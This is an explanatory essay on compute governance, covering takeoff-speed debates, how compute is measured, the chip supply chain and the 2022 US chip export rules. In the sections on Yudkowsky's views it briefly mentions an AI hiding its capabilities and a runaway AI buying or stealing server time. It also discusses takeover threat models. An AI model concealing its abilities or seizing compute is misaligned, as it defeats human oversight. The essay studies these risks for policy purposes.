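# Compute governance and the turn to AI policy: did new levers or more time make policy work look worthwhile?

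## Background: takeoff speed, compute and the early doubt about policy

Compute governance means controlling computing power, or using information about it, to shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Its best-known instruments are the US licence rules of October 2022 for exports of advanced chips to China, and laws that attach duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The idea gained support between about 2018 and 2023 among people who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction.

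Many earlier writers with the same worry had expected little from governments. They thought AI might pass from ordinary to superhuman ability within days, inside one secretive project, on computers that anyone could buy or rent. By 2023 many people in the field had come to expect a slower transition, and some had come to see chips as something a state could count and withhold. Either change would make policy work look more useful, but they happened close together, so separating their effects takes some care.

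### Compute, data and algorithms

Developers build today's AI systems by training them. A model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on a long series of examples, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and people run the model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training a large model takes many chips working together for weeks or months. Running it takes far less computing per answer, but the total grows with the number of users.

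Compute means the computing power that goes into both activities, and also the chips that supply it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Researchers describe the size of a training run by its total FLOP. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is a speed, and readers often confuse the two. For language models a common rule of thumb puts training compute at

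C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take some 475 years over that. Ten thousand such chips would take about 17 days.

The other two inputs are data (the text, images or records that a model learns from) and algorithms (the methods by which it learns). Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, and researchers call the ratio of capability to compute algorithmic efficiency. In a September 2023 talk, Tom Davidson, who models the pace of AI progress, guessed that software progress, meaning every source of improvement other than compute, had driven about half of all AI progress over the previous five years (Davidson 2024,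 *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*). If that guess is roughly right, a government that controls chips controls a large part of AI progress, but not the large part that comes from software.

### What takeoff speed measures

Takeoff is AI's transition from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. Takeoff speed is separate from when takeoff starts, so someone can expect human-level AI to arrive in 2100 and still expect takeoff to last only a few hours.

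The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience, sorted takeoffs by duration. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he defined a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. Later writers wanted a measure that was easier to observe. In a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on the growth of the world economy, discussed below.

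These measures of takeoff speed differ, which has caused a good deal of confusion. The "slow" takeoff that Christiano described could take a few years, which is only moderate on Bostrom's scale. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because readers will take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is a long way off.

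Two kinds of takeoff matter most for policy. A fast local takeoff happens entirely within a single project, over days to months, before outsiders can respond. A gradual takeoff takes years, involves many organisations and has visible effects along the way.

### The objection from time

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated, in a long series of blog posts, whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky expected a sudden event, while Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors and no single decisive moment.

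Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013) gave his reasons at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The paper starts from a 1965 remark by the statistician I. J. Good that if a machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, it also surpasses them at designing machines, so it can build a better successor, which can build a better one again. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

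Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. Engineers use *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out. The Chicago pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Enrico Fermi's team let the pile run for twenty-eight minutes and then shut it down.

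Yudkowsky sketched three futures for AI along the same lines, while warning that he meant no argument by analogy:

- With *k* below one, each gain in intelligence buys a smaller one and progress stalls.
- With *k* a little above one, AI speeds up the whole economy by degrees, on a timescale that "gives humans some chance to react".
- With *k* far above one and a short cycle of reinvestment, a single system pulls away from everybody else.

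He thought the runaway case was the most likely, and he leaned towards a local version of it, in which one project gets there through a discovery it has not shared. A rival seven days behind would then be far behind technologically. He did not claim to know how long the climb to superintelligence would last, and said it "might be months or years, or days or seconds".

The 2013 paper does not quite argue against policy, though many people read it that way. Yudkowsky wrote that he was greatly uncertain how outsiders might react during the climb, and he asked readers to set that question aside and assume that nobody was deliberately holding the AI back. Governments are therefore absent from the scenario by assumption. The pessimistic conclusion about policy follows only if a legislature also cannot act in the time available, which is obvious if the climb takes days or seconds but needs an argument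 if it takes years.

Carl Shulman had come closer to stating the political problem. The abstract of *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) describes the view that an intelligence explosion would go so fast that "biological humans would lack time for extensive deliberation" about it or for supervising it. States can punish a breach of a nuclear treaty after the fact because the offender is still weak enough to punish. Shulman and Stuart Armstrong (2011) observed that a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be too powerful to punish by the time anyone imposed sanctions.

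A fast local takeoff also changes whom it is worth talking to. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later review of the dispute, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) reasoned that if takeoff is fast, then when transformative AI arrives, the conventional wisdom will still be that it is thirty years off. In that case, the technical safety work has to be complete beforehand, with no chance of trial and error, and whoever builds the first system decides the outcome without needing to lobby a government. On that view, time spent on the technical problem, or on persuading the likely builders to take it seriously, is worth far more than time spent persuading governments.

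### The objection from visibility

There was also a reason for pessimism about policy that didn't depend on takeoff speed. If a handful of people can build a dangerous AI on ordinary computers, a government has nothing to inspect or withhold.

Shulman and Armstrong made this case by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme needs rare radioactive material and large specialised equipment, and inspectors can look for both. AI research, they wrote, "can proceed with only skilled researchers and computing hardware". To verify a treaty, inspectors would have to watch scientists and computers throughout every signatory country, which they thought far more intrusive than anything in nuclear arms control. They raised the worry about covert breakouts in the same short passage, which may be why later readers have tended to treat the two points as one.

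Yudkowsky also discussed hardware, but he argued that a runaway AI would not need to wait for new chip factories, because it could rewrite its own software or buy or steal time on existing servers. To support this, he noted that a hundredfold return that takes a year is vastly inferior to a return of one part in a thousand every hour, which compounds to more than six-thousandfold over a year. An AI with that choice would improve its code first and make chips later. Bostrom's related term "hardware overhang" refers to the possibility that, when somebody writes human-level software, the world already has enough computers to run a huge number of copies or to run it very fast.

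For both men, the existing stock of computers explains why takeoff could be fast. Shulman and Armstrong used the easy availability of hardware to explain why a treaty would be hard to check. Both arguments assume that the machines are already out there, so the objection that governments would have no time to act is easily confused with the objection that they would have nothing to monitor, but either can hold without the other. If takeoff is fast but needs an enormous number of specialised chips, a government could not improvise a response once takeoff had started, but rules it had made years before about who may own such chips would already be in force. David Manheim later made a case for governance under fast takeoff. If takeoff is gradual but needs only a few ordinary machines, governments would have years to hold hearings, fund research and pass liability laws, but they would still have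 no practical way of stopping a determined group.

How much hardware a dangerous system would need is an empirical question, and the early texts are less settled on it than their reputation suggests. Yudkowsky's 2013 list of ways an intelligence explosion might begin included someone with money applying "an unprecedented amount of computing power" to algorithms that happen to scale. Such a project would be large and unusual. He added in a footnote that if differences in researchers' ability matter most, one should want the well-intentioned projects to have the smartest people, and if differences in hardware matter most, one should want them to have the most computing resources. He was already treating compute as an instrument of policy, though he was thinking of helping the good projects and did not mention denying chips to the others.

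Shulman's 2009 abstract mentions another objection that fits neither heading. Several authors had called for regulation to slow the field down, and proponents of the intelligence explosion had replied that it would fail because countries compete, so researchers or firms facing strict rules in one place can work under lax ones elsewhere. More time would not obviously solve this problem. A chip that only a few firms can make might help, if their governments agree.

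### Writers who expected governments to matter

Doubt about policy was common among these writers but not universal, and some of those who described the difficulties most sharply thought states would be central. Shulman and Armstrong, the clearest example, expected that a state which took AI's potential seriously would have strong incentives to advance research and to take control of any system capable of an intelligence explosion. They compared the likely gaps between rivals with the nuclear record, in which the first five powers tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Even a gap of a few months could be decisive if progress had sped up enough in the meantime.

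They also thought that states had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons. The world can bear the added danger of one more nuclear power because deterrence still works, but an intelligence explosion anywhere would expose every country to an accident that could kill everyone, or to domination by whoever controls the result. They concluded that the case for agreement is stronger for AI but the practical obstacles are larger, which is much more hopeful than saying that policy is pointless. They also suggested a way past the obstacles. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, those powers might use them to enforce safety rules.

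The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with large-scale future suffering, published an essay that goes further. *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* argues that governments will probably dominate AI development in the end. It cites the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as evidence of what the US government can do when it tries. It also quotes Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, as saying that governments, once serious, are likely to "out-resource any private company". The essay includes all the sceptics' objections, but treats them as exceptions to the state control it generally expects. Private research might escape nationalisation if an unexpected foom, or very fast takeoff, happens before anyone realises what is coming. The developers might also stay hidden for long enough, though this becomes less likely as state surveillance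 improves, or move to a country that shelters them.

Yudkowsky also allowed that the difference between a local and a global outcome might be "narrow enough to depend on policy decisions", in which case it would be feasible to build up a well-meaning project with a sufficient lead in funding, computers and researchers. He gave this possibility a single paragraph in a long paper, and the policy he had in mind was sponsoring one project, not regulation.

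### Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff

In February 2018 Christiano published an essay called "Takeoff speeds", which made new arguments for Hanson's side of the old debate. His test for a slow takeoff, as AI Impacts records it, is that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and likewise over eight years before it does so within two. The world economy now takes roughly 25 years to double, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. Christiano was therefore forecasting several years in which growth is already far outside historical experience but slow enough for people to see what is happening.

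The argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one. If the powerful AI could transform the world, the slightly worse one will still be extremely useful, so people will use it and the economy will speed up. The most powerful systems will therefore arrive in a world that weaker systems have already transformed. Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it.

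The standard counterexample is human evolution. Chimpanzee brains are fairly similar to ours, yet a modest further change produced a species with mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution had never been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI companies, he argued, select for usefulness all the time and will not miss an easy tenfold gain for long.

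Yudkowsky was not persuaded. In a written exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he granted that every powerful system has precursors but denied that this tells us much. He wrote that there was an almost critical nuclear pile "one hour earlier" than the first critical one. An AI with 95% of the necessary technology, he argued, might have far less than 95% of the effect, either because some threshold of ability matters or because regulators keep it out of the economy. It might also hide what it can do. He expected world output to stay on trend until the end came abruptly. The two men disagreed about how technical progress turns into effects that outsiders can see, and past growth curves cannot settle the question, since they read the same history in opposite ways. Alexander reports that Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

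Alexander argued that the slower people expect takeoff to be, the less they should focus on getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more on building the capacity to steer governments and companies. A slow takeoff would leave time to test weaker systems and win officials' support.

That weakens the objection about time, although it does not show that anyone would use the time well. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky mocked the idea that a world with alarming AI would be "freaking out" in any useful way. He pointed out that the world had been alarmed about Covid, yet it let the US Food and Drug Administration carry on at its usual pace, and rich countries did not scramble to build more vaccine factories once they had their own supplies. He added that this was a general complaint about the essay, not an argument about takeoff speed. The complaint is still fair, because a few years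 of visible change is short by the standards of treaties, and a government can watch a problem grow for that long and still do the wrong thing.

Christiano's essay hardly weakens the objection from visibility, because a forecast of growth in world output leaves open how many chips an advanced system needs, who owns them and whether an inspector could find them. If anything, a gradual takeoff could make control harder. In Yudkowsky's picture of an extremely global takeoff, many AI projects trade improvements freely, so no one of them matters much. Alexander saw many opportunities to influence events in a gradual takeoff, but no real place from which to control them. Gradual change does help a little, because it brings products, revenues and large firms, which states have long experience of regulating. Customers make such firms easy to see whatever hardware they use, but the early pessimists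 were worried about groups that have no customers.

By 2018 there was an argument that governments might have years to act, but it didn't cover what they could act on. If the added time made policy work look worthwhile, people who came to expect a gradual takeoff should have turned to policy whether or not they thought about chips. If a new lever did, people who still expected a fast takeoff should have turned to policy as well, and their proposals should be about compute. Other causes are possible too, such as the public starting to use AI and politicians starting to ask about it. The question is whether time or levers changed the value of policy work, and how much these other causes contributed.

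## 2018 to 2021: researchers identify chips as a point of control

Christiano's essay left open what a government with a few extra years could act on. A month later, in March 2018, *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang 2018) offered one answer, computing hardware. Hwang, an affiliate of the MIT Media Lab, complained that most studies of AI mentioned computing power as a cause of the recent breakthroughs and then dropped the subject. He thought hardware also helped determine who could build and govern AI.

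He concluded that hardware offers "one tangible point of control" to people looking for a policy lever. He expected research, software and specialists to become harder for a state to control, because researchers publish their methods, companies give away their software tools, and more people learn to use them every year. Chips come from a few firms with large factories in fixed locations, and one advanced factory could cost $20 billion. Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once and that most AI researchers used for training. It had 72.8% of the GPU market in the third quarter of 2017, and AMD had the rest. Neither firm made its own chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which made many of Nvidia's best GPUs, had 59% of the world market for contract chip-making in 2016, and its nearest competitor had 11%.

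He also expected training to stay in a few large data centres, because it uses so much computation and electricity, while trained models would spread to cameras and other devices. If he was right, regulators could find the makers of the most advanced models far more easily than their users.

The harms Hwang discussed were surveillance, unemployment and conflict between states, not human extinction. He also warned that chips might not remain a useful point of control. Researchers were working on methods that learn from a handful of examples, which would need less computation, and he thought worries about access to chips could speed up that work. Other methods increased the need for computation. In self-play, for instance, a program learns by competing against copies of itself, so its developer uses computation instead of collecting data.

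### Measuring the growth of compute

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported in OpenAI's *AI and compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, the traditional pace of improvement in chips, it would have grown only sevenfold.

The body of the post, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* analysis, shows how an outsider can make such an estimate. AlexNet, a program that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the current wave of AI, took five to six days to train on two gaming graphics cards. Each card could do at most 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second, and the analysts assumed it achieved a third of that. Multiplying the number of cards by their speed, the share of that speed in use and the training time gives

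2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 0.33 × 475,000 seconds ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

They also counted the arithmetic operations in the network directly and got 4.7 × 10¹⁷. They claimed their estimates across all the systems were accurate only to within a factor of two or three, but nobody has a comparable calculation for ideas or data quality.

Most of the growth came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Between 2012 and 2014, most notable results needed one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large results used ten to a hundred, and by 2018 the hardware for the largest runs cost several million dollars. This matters more to a regulator than the headline number, because someone buying thousands of chips is much easier to notice than someone buying two.

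Amodei and Hernandez urged early work on safety and malicious use, but did not suggest restricting anyone's access to chips. A later addendum advised governments to consider more funding for academic AI research, some of which was becoming expensive. Amodei and Hernandez also doubted that the trend could continue forever, and Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, argued that growth at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. OpenAI's estimate of the world's total hardware budget, $1 trillion a year, supports him. At constant chip prices, spending that starts at a few million dollars and rises tenfold each year would reach that total in five or six years.

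An appendix lists important results that needed little compute. One is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. The training run it reports took about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/900 of what a large translation system in the same analysis needed. An official watching for big chip purchases would have missed the transformer in 2017, but would have had a better chance of noticing the firms that later trained huge ones.

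### Scaling laws

In 2018 the link between compute and ability was an observation about 15 well-known systems. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues gave it a formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, which is the average error a model makes in predicting the next token. As long as model size and data grew along with compute, the loss followed a power law:

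L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C the training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%, and the pattern held over many orders of magnitude. A developer could train some small models, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of a far larger model before paying for it.

In May 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. That was about 600,000 times the compute used to train AlexNet. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples, although its developers had trained it only to predict text.

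Together, the two papers gave a reason to think that anyone who wanted the most capable model would need a great many chips, and that the number would keep rising, though neither paper proposed controlling chips. They are less help in judging what a particular model can do. The formula predicts average error on text, and a regulator cannot tell from a model's FLOP count whether it can help design a virus or deceive its users.

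### How firms make an AI chip

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019, funded largely by Open Philanthropy. Over the next two years, its researchers worked out which steps in chip-making a government could control. CSET's April 2020 report, *AI Chips*, describes the industry's shift from general-purpose chips towards ones specialised for AI. This shift helps regulators because they can restrict AI chips without affecting those in cars and washing machines.

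A single chip often needs more than a thousand production steps and crosses borders seventy times or more, according to *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021). The process starts with design, in which engineers decide what the chip should do, draw up its circuits and plan their layout. They need specialised software because a modern chip has billions of transistors, or tiny switches, too many to place by hand. Nvidia is still the dominant designer of AI chips, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres.

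A factory, or fab, then builds the chip in layers on a thin disc of silicon known as a wafer. For each layer:

1. A deposition tool covers the wafer with a film of material.
2. The fab coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical.
3. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, which transfers the pattern to the coating.
4. An etching tool carves the same pattern into the film underneath.
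5. The fab strips off the coating and polishes the surface flat for the next layer.

A chip can have dozens of layers, and inspection tools check the wafer throughout. Engineers label generations of chips in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean finer, denser circuits. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. One of these machines cost more than $100 million in 2019 (Khan, 2019, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*). ASML also led the market for the next most advanced type, argon fluoride immersion machines, where its only competitor was Nikon of Japan.

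Very few firms can afford to run a leading-edge fab. GlobalFoundries, the biggest contract manufacturer with fabs in the United States, announced in 2018 that it would not develop processes more advanced than 12 nm. TSMC has pulled further ahead since then and makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, with Samsung and Intel as its only close competitors.

An AI chip also has to fetch a model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory reduces the delay by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

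In the last step, packaging, a plant cuts the wafer into separate chips, mounts them, encloses them in a protective case and tests them. Khan and colleagues described ordinary packaging as labour-intensive, with the lowest barriers to entry in the supply chain, and it was one of the areas where China was strongest. Advanced AI chips need a more difficult kind of packaging, in which the processor and its memory stacks sit together on a shared silicon base, and TSMC does most of that work too.

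Most users rent time on the finished chips from cloud providers, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. This gives a government another small group of firms to deal with after the chips have left the factory.

Khan and colleagues also estimated how much each step adds to the value of the world's semiconductors, and where the leading firms are headquartered. The figures are for 2019 and cover all types of chips.

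| Step | Share of total value | Largest shares of the step | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 1.5% | United States 96% | under 1% |
| Chip design | 29.8% | United States 47%, South Korea 19% | 5% |
| Wafers | 2.5% | Japan 56%, Taiwan 16% | 4% |
| Fabrication tools | 14.9% | United States 44%, Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | United States 33%, South Korea 22%, Taiwan 19% | 7% |
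| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | Taiwan 29%, United States 28% | 14% |

Some of the steps that make up the least value are the hardest to replace. Design software makes up 1.5% of the value, but nobody can design a modern chip without it, and nearly all of it is American. The US was weaker in fabrication than its share in that row suggests, because the share includes Intel, which made chips mainly to its own designs. Nvidia and AMD relied on foreign factories for their most advanced products.

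### Which step to control

The policy argument in CSET's reports was about China. Khan judged that lithography was the main chokepoint. He calculated that if the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all refused to sell China advanced equipment, Chinese fabs would eventually be unable to make anything better than 90 nm chips. Leading AI chips needed 16 nm or less. China lacked the know-how that engineers acquire over years of practice, so it could not simply buy a machine and copy it. Khan thought China would very probably fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years.

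According to an endnote in the same brief, lithography equipment for 45 nm and below was already on the control lists of the US and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries. Governments often granted export licences for it, though, so he was mainly proposing that they start refusing. He also noted that equipment makers would lose revenue (Applied Materials earned 30% of its revenue in China), that some might move abroad to escape the rules, and that China might retaliate.

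Two months later, Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, considered other candidates for export controls. He thought controls on general-purpose AI software would not work, because companies release it online for free and want it widely used, and that they would mainly hurt American firms and antagonise their researchers. Existing rules covered software and data with a specific military use. He considered chip manufacturing equipment a better target because it is large, rare, expensive and easy to track, and firms in a few democracies make nearly all of it.

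Flynn advised against broad controls on the chips themselves for the time being, because they could help China's chip industry grow while it could still buy manufacturing equipment from abroad. His example was the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. When US controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors, China used a locally designed chip, possibly made with imported equipment. TaihuLight was the world's fastest computer for two years, and Chinese chip-makers gained experience and hundreds of millions of dollars in sales that would otherwise have gone to Intel.

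*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) proposed a sequence of controls. The allies should first deny China the equipment, materials and software needed to make advanced chips, so that it would stay dependent on imports. They could then monitor chip exports and block those intended for purposes such as military AI, nuclear weapons design or surveillance, while allowing ordinary commercial sales. Khan also listed controls on cloud computing as an option, since a firm that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them. The US chip restrictions of October 2022 used these chokepoints, and CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes keeping control of them as a continuing aim of US policy.

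Khan and Flynn gave reasons of national security and human rights, which would persuade an official who had never heard of takeoff. This makes their work hard to use as evidence on whether levers drew people worried about catastrophe into policy. It shows that a lever existed and that ordinary foreign-policy reasons could justify using it. It also shows that Open Philanthropy, at least, was funding policy research before anyone had published the detailed case for the lever.

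### From trade policy to AI safety

Lennart Heim's series *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) connected the chip research with the worry about catastrophe. He used "transformative AI" to mean AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Heim, an electrical engineer on a summer fellowship at Stanford, spent about 300 hours on the project and described the result as exploratory.

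He updated the OpenAI figures with 45 systems from 2012 to mid-2021 and found that training compute had doubled every 6.2 months. That is nearly a fourfold increase each year, compared with the roughly tenfold increase Amodei and Hernandez had found. The slower rate was easier to sustain but still far faster than the rate at which chips improved. He also cautioned against measuring compute only by the number of operations, because memory and the connections between chips limit performance too.

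He listed features that make compute easier to control than talent, ideas or data. Large computers take up space, use a lot of energy and depend on a concentrated supply chain, a point for which he drew on CSET's work. A government could use those features to keep compute away from developers who neglect safety. He also wanted researchers to disclose the compute used for each system, ideally as a condition of publication.

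Heim's *Compute governance and conclusions* (2021), the governance instalment, appeared that October. His impression from conversations was that people in AI governance agreed more about compute than about anything else they worked on. They wanted to limit less cautious actors' access to it but had not settled on particular policies. He wrote in a footnote that, within the next few decades, governments might legally classify AI hardware as a weapon and were somewhat likely to tighten export restrictions on it, which they did within a year.

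CSET's reports were about how one group of countries could keep an advantage over another, whereas Heim was asking how to restrain a careless developer, including one at home. Both goals depend on there being few suppliers, but they call for different rules. An export licence requirement can stop chips from leaving the country, but it doesn't restrict an American company that trains a dangerous model in the United States.

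### The full theory

In February 2024, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutes published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), the most complete account of compute governance so far. They argued that four properties of compute together make it a better target for governance than the other inputs to AI.

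Computing power is easier to detect than algorithms or data. An algorithm can fit in a short document and a dataset on a few disks, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, and outsiders can find a building like that.

Chips are *excludable* because they are physical objects. A seller can refuse to hand one over, and while one person is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and no government can take back a published method from everyone who has read it.

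Compute is quantifiable: chips and operations can be counted, and a reported total can be checked. Data has a measurable size, but its quality matters just as much, and algorithms have no natural unit.

The chip supply chain is concentrated in a few firms that dominate design, EUV lithography and fabrication, and competitors can't replace them quickly. Algorithms and data are less concentrated, since any capable researcher can come up with a new algorithm and much training data comes from the open internet.

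In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong compared AI with nuclear weapons to show why a treaty would be hard to check. Thirteen years later, Sastry and colleagues used a nuclear comparison as part of the case for control, in an appendix on the analogy between compute and uranium.

They described three ways a government could use these properties. One is to improve *visibility*, meaning its knowledge of who is building what. Officials can already use public figures to estimate what a developer can train. They could also require AI developers and cloud providers to report large training runs, or set up an international registry of AI chips. A more ambitious idea is to monitor what large computers are doing without exposing the user's data or code.

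Governments could also change the *allocation* of compute to influence who builds AI, what they build and when. They could subsidise chips for beneficial research, spread computing capacity more evenly within and between countries, build a joint international project, or change the total supply to speed up or slow down the whole field. Funding academic research, as OpenAI advised, is one example, and an export ban is another.

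The third use is *enforcement*. A large training run depends on thousands of chips constantly exchanging results. If manufacturers limited how fast each chip could communicate with large numbers of others, buyers could still run small jobs but could not easily combine the chips for a huge one. Hardware could also let an authority enforce rules remotely. Alternatively, several parties could share control of a computer so that none could start a risky training run alone.

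Sastry and colleagues reported that some of these proposals were in pilot schemes and others needed basic research, and they disagreed among themselves about which were desirable. A reporting duty requires a law and a form, but remote enforcement requires chips that mostly did not exist yet, and replacing the chips already in use would take years. The theory as a whole is therefore stronger than the tools a government could have used in 2024.

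### Privacy, power and other risks

Heim, Anderljung and colleagues warned in the opening lines of *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a short summary of the paper, that governing compute could bring new risks to society. The most immediate risk is to privacy, because a cloud provider that has to report on its customers must learn something about what they do. Records of who is training which model could also expose commercial secrets or military plans, and a registry of the world's AI chips would be a valuable target for spies.

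Concentration of power is harder to deal with. A body that can decide who may train advanced AI has great influence over a technology that could be a source of great power. The body might favour companies it already works with, or a government might use its powers against opponents. The features that make compute governable increase this danger, because whoever controls a few firms can control everyone who depends on them.

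Sastry and colleagues proposed several safeguards. They said governments should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, use methods that protect privacy, and restrict compute in advance only where the risk justifies acting before harm occurs. Governments should also review the list of controlled technology periodically, since chips that are exceptional today will be ordinary later, and attach legal limits and fair procedures to every control.

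The exemption for small users addresses most of the privacy worry because it keeps students, hobbyists and most businesses out of the system. Little protection is lost if the danger does come from the largest models. The exemption does much less about concentrated power, because the firms and officials at the top remain in the system. Legal limits and fair procedures would help with that, but they depend on courts and legislatures willing to restrain the government, which are scarce in the countries where abuse is most likely.

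The nineteen researchers also acknowledged that compute controls could fail. Better algorithms and better chips lower the cost of reaching a given ability, so any fixed limit weakens over time. Some specialised models, such as ones for military use, might be dangerous while needing little compute. Restricted buyers have reasons to smuggle chips, find substitutes or build their own supply chain, as Flynn had warned in 2020. The researchers therefore presented compute as one part of AI governance, with other methods for dangers that don't involve large data centres.

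### An old power with a new use

Governments restricted access to computers long before anyone proposed doing so for AI safety, so much of the law that CSET wanted to use was already in force. Hwang described US rules that sorted countries into tiers and required a government review before computers above a certain performance could be exported. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped sales of advanced processors to Chinese research sites linked to the supercomputer Tianhe-2. Over the next two years the US government blocked Chinese bids for the American assets of Aixtron, a German firm, and for Lattice Semiconductor, an American chip company.

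Leading AI research had come to need far more chips. In 2012, no export rule could have kept two gaming cards from a determined researcher. Those cards would have needed about 9,500 years to train GPT-3, on the OpenAI analysts' assumptions about speed. Over the same period, the supply of the most advanced chips came to depend on fewer companies, as GlobalFoundries stopped competing to make them and production came to require ASML's EUV machines. Shulman and Armstrong had not missed an obvious lever in 2011, because a researcher with ordinary equipment could still work near the front of the field.

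Scaling therefore did more than discovery to make compute a policy lever. Researchers still deserve credit for noticing early and for two contributions that were not obvious. Khan and Flynn identified which steps were worth controlling and in what order. Heim, and later Sastry and colleagues, extended the idea from foreign rivals to any developer, and from refusing sales to measurement and reporting. The US government was already so worried about Chinese chip-making that it might well have restricted exports without this research. A rule about the compute used to build a domestic company's model seems less likely to have emerged without it.

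The scaling laws also make it harder to separate the effect of new levers from that of more time. They made chips look like a lever, since better models needed many more chips. They also fit Christiano's picture of gradual progress, because they showed performance improving smoothly with compute. They do not prove him right, since a particular skill can appear suddenly even while average error falls smoothly. But someone who read Kaplan's paper in 2020 could have come away with both more faith in chip controls and a stronger expectation of a gradual takeoff, and their later interest in policy would not show which had mattered.

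## October 2022: the United States restricts chip exports to China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export licences, issued a rule meant to stop China from buying the most powerful AI chips or making its own. With this rule, the department began to use the chokepoints that CSET had mapped. Earlier US controls had mostly named particular companies or military users, but the new limits on AI chips covered the whole of China. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, described this change to The Wire China, a business magazine, as "a very big turning point" in trade between the two countries.

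The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), fills thirty pages of the US government's official journal. Most of its provisions work through licences. An exporter must apply for one to send a listed item to China, and in most cases the bureau applies a "presumption of denial", which is close to a ban in practice because the bureau refuses unless it finds a strong reason to agree.

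### What the rule covers

The bureau added advanced computing chips to the US list of controlled goods, along with computers and components that contain them. Exporters need a licence to ship them to China or transfer them within the country. A related provision covers a wider range of goods if they are going into a Chinese supercomputer. The bureau defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 10¹⁷ 64-bit operations a second, or twice as many 32-bit ones, in a space of about 1,200 cubic metres.

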